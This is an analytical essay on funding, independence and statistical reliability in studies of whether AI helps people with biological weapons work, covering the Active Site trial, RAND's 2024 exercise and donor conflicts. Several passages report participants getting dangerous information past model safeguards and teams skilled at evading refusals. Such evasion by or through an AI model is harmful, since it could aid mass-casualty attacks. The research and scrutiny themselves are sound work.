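SecureBio sometimes charges companies for the costs of its model assessments and sometimes takes no money, and it promises to disclose which. Under its rules, payment never depends on the result, and SecureBio chooses its own methods, controls its interpretation and publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot remove findings for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

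Those rules fit awkwardly with Anthropic's treatment of SecureBio, which it has placed in the lowest of three tiers of evaluator access, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Even if Anthropic cannot delete an unfavourable sentence, it can refuse to approve the whole report, which gives it a great deal of control. It may never use that power, and the pilot was published. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

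SecureBio also helped create some of the tests Anthropic uses, including the long virology tasks, a virology benchmark and a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past the companies that screen orders for it. This work gives SecureBio the expertise to review the chapter, but it also means SecureBio may have to judge conclusions that rest partly on its own tests. A reviewer who had no part in making them might be quicker to question whether they measure the right thing.

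### The paid contractors

Most of the outside help described in Anthropic's system cards comes from suppliers, who provide tasks, grading or participants and leave the decision to the developer. Deloitte had the broadest role in the Opus 4 evaluations. It graded the main uplift trial, questioned the models, wrote the 33 weapons questions and helped develop the virology tasks. It also tested Mythos 5 in 2026. The public reads Deloitte's findings in Anthropic's summaries, which are mostly a sentence or two long.

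Kalkar and colleagues warn about the pressure of repeat business. A firm may feel this pressure even if the client never demands a particular result, because it learns which methods the client finds useful and which criticisms lead to awkward meetings. The grader of an uplift trial can influence the result because the uplift ratio depends on the rubric. Deloitte revised its rubric between rounds, and Anthropic used the new version to recalculate the uplift of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as 1.53. Anthropic had a good reason to do this, since it put the old and new models on the same scale. But outsiders can't see either rubric, so they can't tell how much the change affected the numbers.

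The published results show no sign that Deloitte skewed its findings to please Anthropic. Deloitte reported increased risk from Opus 4, and later found Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic hired it again after the Opus 4 finding, but one repeat contract is weak evidence that contractors can report unfavorable results without losing work.

Signature Science, which worked on the virology tasks with Deloitte and SecureBio, designs tests of whether AI models help people with biological and chemical laboratory work. Signature Science (2026) says that it provides such studies and that its biosafety lead was among the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed. Some of what researchers know about the problems of uplift studies therefore comes from people who sell the studies. These people are well placed to know where the studies go wrong, but they have less reason to ask whether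 a client should buy something else.

In cybersecurity, contractors can influence a result by deciding what counts as difficult. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had built hacking challenges with "expert partners" and rated the challenges' difficulty with SOLVE, a system published by the security company Irregular. SOLVE gives each challenge a score from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how hard it is to find and exploit the weakness. Anthropic also gave a rough working time for each difficulty category, from under an hour and a half for easy challenges to well over four hours for hard ones. If the challenges are easier than their labels suggest, the model will look more dangerous than it is, and the reverse error would make it look safer.

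The cyberattack tests examined the model working alone, and they affected Anthropic's obligations less directly than the biological trials did. The company's scaling policy at the time had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, because Anthropic was unsure whether a single attack could do catastrophic damage. A worrying result could still lead the company to add protections, but no threshold required it to.

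Faculty, an AI company now owned by the consulting firm Accenture, has moved from supplying tests towards a broader evaluation role. In 2025 it helped Anthropic develop computer-based tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens. Its specialists also read transcripts of the models' attempts, and Anthropic's outside partners helped set the thresholds for judging them. On four of the six tasks, every model scored clearly below the level of concern. On the other two, some of the higher scores were unreliable because the models could find answers in the literature or recall them from training.

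By October 2026 Anthropic was describing Faculty as one of its outside evaluators, alongside SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Reuters reported that the planned work with Faculty included model evaluations, attempts to make models misbehave, and checks on whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage and had more limited publication rights. Faculty knows Anthropic's methods, which should make it more efficient than a new evaluator, but it also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic to protect, and Anthropic chose it for the job.

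## The Active Site laboratory trial, paid for by an industry body and philanthropies

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly tested whether AI helps people write plans. Carrying out a plan also takes laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive in a dish, so in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a trial in a working laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt techniques used in building a virus, and about as many succeeded without AI as with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest of its kind.

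Three organisations paid for the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers fund through membership fees; Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a philanthropy. Developers therefore helped pay for testing their own products, but through an intermediary and alongside funders with other interests.

### What the novices did

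Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions available to them. Full attendance would have totaled 23,868 participant-hours.

Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Both groups had the internet. The 76 people in the control group had AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Staff supervised safety and gave participants a list of goals, but left them to work out the methods and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

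The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters separate from the model, so a model could still refuse a request because of its training. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the access more cautiously than Hong and colleagues do, writing in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that some of the relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed.

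There were five tasks, all with low-risk materials. To count as a success on the main measure, a participant had to complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
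| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77) | 7% (5 of 76) |

The difference on the main measure was far from statistically significant. Among the individual tasks, cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

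AI probably did improve cell culture, as Hong and colleagues conclude, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They used a one-sided test and did not correct for multiple comparisons across the four individual tasks, arguing that each task is a distinct skill. They announced both choices before they knew who had used AI. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in 2024, however, even the result for regular attenders would not have been statistically significant.

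The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the comparison group. (Active Site's own summary gives the figure as 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who fails an early step also fails the later ones, so a few people who started well could tilt a whole series of comparisons. Marcus's argument about the five tasks in OpenAI's study had the same weakness.

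### Why the result does not show zero uplift

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, that would have meant about 14 successes without AI and 30 with it, a difference the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting. Only nine people across both groups succeeded, so few that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

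Five people in the control group succeeded. The result would have been significant by the trial's own test only if at least 13 people in the AI group had succeeded, a rate more than two and a half times the control group's.

In the control group, the odds of success were 5 to 71 (successes to failures). If AI doubled a novice's odds, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, or nine or ten successes among 77 people. That is a large effect, but the AI group would still usually fall short of the 13 successes needed. Hong and colleagues put the trial's power to detect a doubling at about 36%, so a null result was more likely than not even if AI was that helpful. The power to detect a tripling of the odds was 73%. The trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

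The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in participants' ability. The results suggest that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less trust than a registered result because the researchers built the model after seeing how few people had succeeded. They write that it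 likely rules out effects above 2.62, which is a fair claim about the average novice using these models on these tasks, but not about much beyond that.

The trial ruled out a gain as large as the one the researchers had planned for, which was nearly 22 percentage points. By a standard formula, AI's effect on the rate of completing the core tasks lies between a drop of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. This is strong evidence that mid-2025 AI did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but the trial provides only weak evidence about whether AI doubled a novice's small chance of success.

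There are also reasons to think the AI could have helped more than it did. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a sick cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For DNA assembly, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials, which a novice is unlikely to notice. More practice might fix some of this, although the participants who used AI most did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

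Participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. So the 5% and 7% are not estimates of how many novices could make a dangerous virus. AI might help more or less with the parts the trial left out than with those it tested.

### What forecasters had expected

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was running. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

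Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they know the work best. Their median forecasts were 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. The groups were so small that the ranking is uncertain, but it makes sense that virologists would guess too high, since people who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn.

Parry and colleagues say that AI was less useful than forecasters expected. That is right in percentage points, and the forecasters were clearly wrong about how often novices with AI would succeed. But their forecasts of 27% and 12% give a ratio of 2.25, which falls inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial was therefore too small to show that they were wrong about how much AI would multiply the success rate.

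The institute also asked how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. These are guesses about a rare event, but recording them before any such trial makes it harder for people to explain away an unwelcome result.

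### Who controlled the trial

According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the study's design but had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. Their clearest source of influence was an advisory board of ten experts, which also advised on the design, weighed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, but Packard did not.

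In June 2025, shortly before the trial began, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* said that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and that this review would determine whether and when they were published. The board that authorised publication included Chris Meserole, whom the Forum's *Our mission* lists as its executive director. The same page says that representatives of member companies oversee the Forum. "Independent" is the wrong word for a board that includes the head of a funding body, although two seats out of ten hardly gave the funders control, and Sentinel Bio's representative had no obvious reason to protect the industry. The paper does not explain how the board reached decisions, so readers can't tell whether one member could have held up publication.

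Hong and colleagues also thank 15 employees of six companies for help with the study's design and operations. Ten of them work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models the participants used. Some contact was unavoidable because the team needed the models without classifiers, but the help extended to the study's design, and the paper doesn't say what the employees suggested or whether the team accepted it.

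The authors declare no competing interests. Such declarations usually cover authors' own finances and positions, and the paper discloses its funders separately, just above. A reader who checked only the declaration would therefore miss nearly everything that bears on the trial's independence.

The trial did, however, have some unusually good protections. Before participants started work, the team registered the design, including the main measure and the one-sided test. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check for tampering. The scientists who judged the work did not know whose it was. Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the samples, but they had no part in the design, the judging or the analysis. The team registered its detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before anyone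 working on the analysis learned who had used AI. It has also published its code.

These protections mattered because the team changed several rules after the trial began. On the second day, it relaxed the entry requirement for the later tasks. After the trial, it lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach the old one. The analysts didn't know which group a lower mark would favour, so they couldn't pick the mark that gave the answer they wanted, as they could have in an open trial.

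So a funder would have found it very hard to bias the measurements. It could have had more influence over publication and the choice of question, for example by steering the researchers towards novices or an eight-week limit. Blinding doesn't prevent either kind of influence. There is no sign that anyone misused this influence, and Hong and colleagues put the post-hoc estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit in their abstract beside the null result, when a team eager to please the industry could have left it for the body of the paper.

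The board approved a result that developers could accept, which is little evidence of how it would have handled one they couldn't, such as 30 people in the AI group succeeding. Complete silence would have been awkward, since the Forum had announced the trial and 77 forecasters knew of it. But the board could have cited the danger of the information as a reason not to publish, and that might have been justified.

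### The AI Safety Fund

Besides paying for this trial, the Forum runs a pooled fund for safety research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund dates from October 2023 and totals more than $10 million. The money came from the Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic sources: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Packard, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor.

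The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed the fund at first. This put another organisation between the developers and the researchers they paid, though Meridian was not cut off from the industry. It promised in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) to draw on the member companies' expertise. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The developers now jointly oversee the body that hands out the money, including what is left of the philanthropists' share, though no single developer controls the fund.

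The fund also limited what its grantees could study. When the first grants went out in April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said that money would go only to research on deployed models. This rule excluded tests of a model before release, when a bad result could still delay the launch. The fund approached the first grantees itself instead of holding an open call.

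Later rounds were open calls. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Two of the projects compare people with and without AI. Morgan State University is studying cybersecurity work, and Nemesys Insights, a research company, has a grant for a benchmark and a human uplift study.

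An earlier grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that has greatly raised concern about AI and biology. SecureBio wrote its 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, on solving practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The companies helped to pay for one of the most alarming results about their own models, which counts in favour of pooled funding. They could still find the benchmark useful as a shared test that is cheap to repeat.

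The benchmark and the trial also show that funding alone is a poor predictor of a study's result. The Forum supported both within about a year, but the benchmark suggested that AI had surpassed the experts, while the trial suggested that this helped novices little in the laboratory.

SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's biological risk assessment, is also tied to the company through at least two grants from a fund that Anthropic helped to start, the second made in the December 2025 round. Anthropic's share of the money is presumably small, and SecureBio's income does not depend on pleasing one company. But the field is small enough that the same few names recur. SecureBio staff also helped with the Active Site trial, and one of them sat on the three-person committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count as regular attenders.

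### The same models and a very different answer

In February 2026, the month the Active Site paper came out, another study of novices found a large benefit from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

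The 4.16 is an odds ratio, though, so it is larger than the proportional increase in accuracy. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score was 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%.

Most of the difference from the Active Site trial probably comes from the tasks. On many of these benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. When a model can already answer a question, a person can simply copy its answer, so uplift is almost guaranteed. In the Active Site trial, the novices had to do the physical laboratory work themselves. The one benchmark on which AI made no clear difference also fits this explanation, because both groups received the key research paper at the start. The control group scored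 slightly higher on that benchmark.

The design was also weaker. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and not having it, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer computer tasks. Some of the participants had evaluated AI models before. According to the abstract, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting dangerous information past the models' safeguards. But the body of the paper defines that figure as the share who gave no indication of difficulty, which doesn't necessarily mean they found it easy. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two papers the most rigorous attempts yet to test biosecurity fears. That description fits the laboratory trial much better than the computer study.

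Most of the study's authors worked at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, or at SecureBio, which wrote at least one of the tests. The acknowledgements thank staff at both and name no outside funder. Both organisations have a professional interest in people taking AI evaluations seriously, which a finding of high uplift encourages. But that interest doesn't explain the gap between the two studies well, because SecureBio staff also helped with the one that found little uplift. The gap is due far more to one study testing people on a screen and the other testing them in a laboratory.

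### Cost and speed

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, works at METR and published his lessons from the trial there. He argues that money is a smaller obstacle than people assume, because some well-known benchmarks cost about as much. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $400,000 and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

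Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat, but Righetti replies that models now beat most of them within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule anything out. He has a point, although trials also go out of date. Four new frontier models came out during this one, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session.

He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and he recommends dedicated teams to repeat such work, funded by pooled company contributions or government institutes. He names Active Site as a good home for it, though as a co-author he is hardly neutral. The advice still seems sound, because a team that has already found a laboratory, passed the ethics reviews and learned how often novices fail would not have to start from nothing.

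A developer may plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, so Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, rather than for every model, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. If a trial then found high uplift, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. He accepts that this wouldn't work for an irreversible release, such as an open-weight model. The developer would also need to have the safeguards ready, since building them can take months.

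Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would use up a fund the size of the AI Safety Fund in under three years. The companies that contribute to the fund could afford that. Trials large enough to detect a doubling of the odds would cost more, though not in proportion to their size, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics accept the trial's result but object to its choice of participants. Trained biologists know what to ask a model and can tell when it is wrong, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can build a virus with AI, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that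 an Army biodefence scientist had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. On these invented figures, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for experts to be as dangerous overall.

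That may not give the novices a decisive advantage. If a novice acting alone had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the expert would need only a 15% chance to match the novices combined. The Active Site result makes such low odds for novices more believable, since about 94% of participants failed at simplified tasks even with the laboratory and materials provided. The critics are probably right that experts matter more for now, at least for the most difficult weapons. Novices could become the bigger worry if AI removed most of the practical difficulty, and detecting that change would require trials like this one.

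Novices also suit an experiment better than experts. Their skills are similar, so random assignment produces comparable groups without an enormous sample. Experts differ so much that a few brilliant virologists in one group could decide the result. Researchers could get around this by having each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and doing the first would have to give no help with the second.

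Righetti agrees that researchers should start piloting studies of experts now, but expects these studies to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new. A realistic test of whether AI helps specialists design a new weapon would also need much closer oversight, because the participants might succeed in designing one.

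## RAND's 2024 exercise and the dispute over philanthropic money

Two years before the Active Site results, RAND published an uplift study whose participants were mostly researchers with relevant experience. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported that teams with a chatbot planned biological attacks no better than teams without one. At the time, critics were accusing one of RAND's large donors of paying for alarming research about AI. RAND's result was reassuring, so it is a useful test of that accusation.

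### The exercise

RAND asked 12 teams of three to play attackers in four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe and a private military company preparing the ground for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, which RAND identified only as "LLM A" or "LLM B". RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a detailed plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

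Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the judges who had given the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and then everyone submitted a final score. RAND multiplied the biological score by the operational score and took the square root, so that strong logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. One team that scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology received 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

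| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference that was far from statistically significant (P = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

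That conclusion is too strong for a study of 12 teams. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. RAND said its sample could have detected a change of about one point, but one point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If chatbots added a point, the study had only about an even chance of detecting it. The low scores are better evidence for RAND's view, since no team with a chatbot produced a satisfactory plan. But no team without one did either, so the task may have been too hard to finish in 80 hours.

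The differences between teams were much larger than any effect of the chatbots. RAND gave the third scenario to three extra teams, all with a chatbot. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The other team was skilled at getting around safeguards and came first. Three teams used LLM B on this scenario, and their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, a gap 18 times the average difference between teams with a chatbot and teams without one. The winning team had an advantage, because only four judges scored its plan and the plan did not go through the meeting that had lowered the others' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, the team seems to have succeeded mostly by reading the academic literature.

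RAND also left the models' safeguards on, so the study partly measured how often they refused. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Refusals probably don't explain the whole result, though, because LLM B answered more readily and its teams still scored lower. The LLM B team in the first scenario was pleased with the model and said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the original 12. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on participants' own reports of uplift, as Anthropic's 2026 biological trial did.

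Mouton and colleagues said they could not tell whether the next models would be good enough to help. Their result, like OpenAI's, is now mainly of historical interest.

### Who paid and who took part

RAND's report says that "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" paid for the research. It names no donor, although it also says RAND is committed to disclosing who funds its published work.

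Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums as he saw fit. Some of that money may have paid for the exercise, but RAND's report doesn't say.

AI companies, which RAND thanks without naming, also contributed by arranging secure access to the models. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that wrote and graded the tasks in OpenAI's study, helped design RAND's exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges. RAND supplied the other participants and two more judges. Half the judges were therefore scoring plans by colleagues, though this gave them no obvious reason to favour the teams with or without a chatbot. The bigger problem is that the RAND and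 OpenAI studies shared a contractor, so they were not two independent confirmations that chatbots did not help.

### The accusation and the replies

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND and other think tanks, and that, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from present harms, such as bias and threats to privacy. She also worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only a few rich companies could satisfy.

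Some of the evidence concerned Jeff Alstott, who oversaw the research portfolio that included RAND's exercise. In April 2023 he sent out a detailed licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said this was because the document wasn't final. On 19 September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. RAND did not yet have the results of its own experiment, since its teams were still questioning the chatbots three days later.

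In December, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that was planning to award AI safety grants without an open competition. They complained that outside groups in this field often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to give evidence for their claims. The letter did not name the planned recipients, but two unnamed sources told Politico that RAND was one of them (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). NIST replied that it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process.

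A footnote in the letter criticised a RAND report on AI and biosecurity for lacking academic peer review. This was presumably the preliminary report of October 2023, in which Mouton and colleagues said that AI could produce concerning text and left its practical effect to future research. The criticism had some merit, since RAND had published the worrying finding before anyone knew whether it mattered in practice. RAND published the null result about a month after the letter.

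In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand documents about RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although they and their staff had ties to both companies.

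RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes his response to reports about the order, in which he described RAND's purpose as researching critical topics and sharing that research.

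Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it also funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He denied that the donors or grantees were trying to make money, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and so help smaller competitors. That last argument holds only for competitors that do not try to build such models, because a start-up that did would face the same rules as OpenAI with much less money to comply with them.

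### What the null result does to the accusation

RAND's study counts against the crude version of the accusation, that donors who fear a catastrophe pay for alarming findings and get them. RAND had just accepted over $15 million from such a donor, and two of its senior people were urging Congress to regulate AI, yet it published a finding that made their case harder to argue. Where Mouton and colleagues overstated their evidence, they made it sound more reassuring than it was. The Active Site trial, which Sentinel Bio helped pay for, also produced a null result. Two studies are not many, but a donor that insisted on alarming findings would have had reason to object to both.

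Donors can also have influence through the people they choose to fund. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, saying it was impressed by his past work on technology and security. A gift like this protects the findings because the donor has no say over individual studies, but a donor who knows how the recipient thinks can influence what he studies without telling him.

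The null result also doesn't resolve Raji's complaint about attention. The study found no uplift in bioweapons planning, but it still focused on bioweapons, and Mouton and colleagues ended it by calling for more and larger studies. Money spent on those studies isn't available for research on bias or privacy.

Her complaint, however, would apply to any donor with priorities. Governments and developers have also paid to study biological misuse, so philanthropists did not invent the question. It is harder to know how much of this research would exist without philanthropic money. My best reading of the record is that philanthropy has affected how much people study catastrophic misuse more than what they find.

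Open Philanthropy does not dispute that its grantees influenced policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, who wrote in 2024 that without them "policymakers would have been slower to act", which he meant as a success. Critics would do better to ask whether lawmakers knew who was paying for the advice than to object to the influence itself.

### How the money reaches researchers now

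Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has given more than $580 million to AI safety. It makes discretionary gifts, as it did with RAND, but it also publishes calls for proposals that describe the work it wants, and researchers compete for those grants.

One call, for tests of what AI agents can do, closed in July 2024 after Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million. In a broader call, Open Philanthropy suggested randomised trials to measure how much more productive people are on real tasks when they have access to language models. Such trials apply the design of an uplift study to ordinary work.

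A third call opened in 2025 and offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. The maximum was more than twice the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial. The call covered tests of model abilities relevant to global catastrophes, better evaluation methods, and ways to give third parties access to models. Coefficient Giving justified it partly by citing developers' promises to act if a model reached a capability threshold, since such promises depend on accurate tests.

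The biosecurity budget is larger. In its *Request for Proposals* for 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year, enough for about 50 trials like Active Site's. But the call covered all kinds of work on preventing and responding to engineered biological threats, and uplift studies are likely to receive only a small part of the money. Applicants started with a proposal of up to 500 words. Coefficient Giving closed the call on 11 May and warned that later proposals would face a high bar.

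The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropies pay for together, has explicitly asked for uplift studies. In draft terms from May 2024, it sought studies of whether language models make biodesign tools, the specialised software used in biological design, more dangerous (AISF, 2024). The funder had largely chosen the question before any researcher applied. Recipients of discretionary gifts can choose their own question, but donors usually give to people they already know, so a stranger with a good idea has a better chance in an open call.

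### Donors with ties to the developers

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner.

The transfer removed his personal financial interest, which was never a convincing motive. The stake was a small part of his fortune of nearly $19 billion in 2023, and he had already promised to give the proceeds away. But if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to spend when Anthropic does well. A charity that holds shares in a developer and pays for studies of that developer's models has a conflict of interest, even if no one personally profits.

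The personal ties were closer than the financial ones. In October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Matheny had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees the company. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who was then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Muehlhauser later recommended the $2.5 million gift that Matheny was to spend.

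Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and considered him "financially disinterested". These replies deal only with money, but a person can want a company to succeed without owning any of it, especially if he helps govern it or his wife runs it.

Open Philanthropy's tie to OpenAI was a $30 million grant it made in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit. Levine said the grant supported safety work and bought no shares.

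Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers personal ties. Staff who investigate grants must list relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with family, close friends and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend that they disclose a conflict to the other people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The policy also discourages them from joining grantees' boards, because a board member's duty of loyalty to the grantee can conflict with their work for Coefficient Giving.

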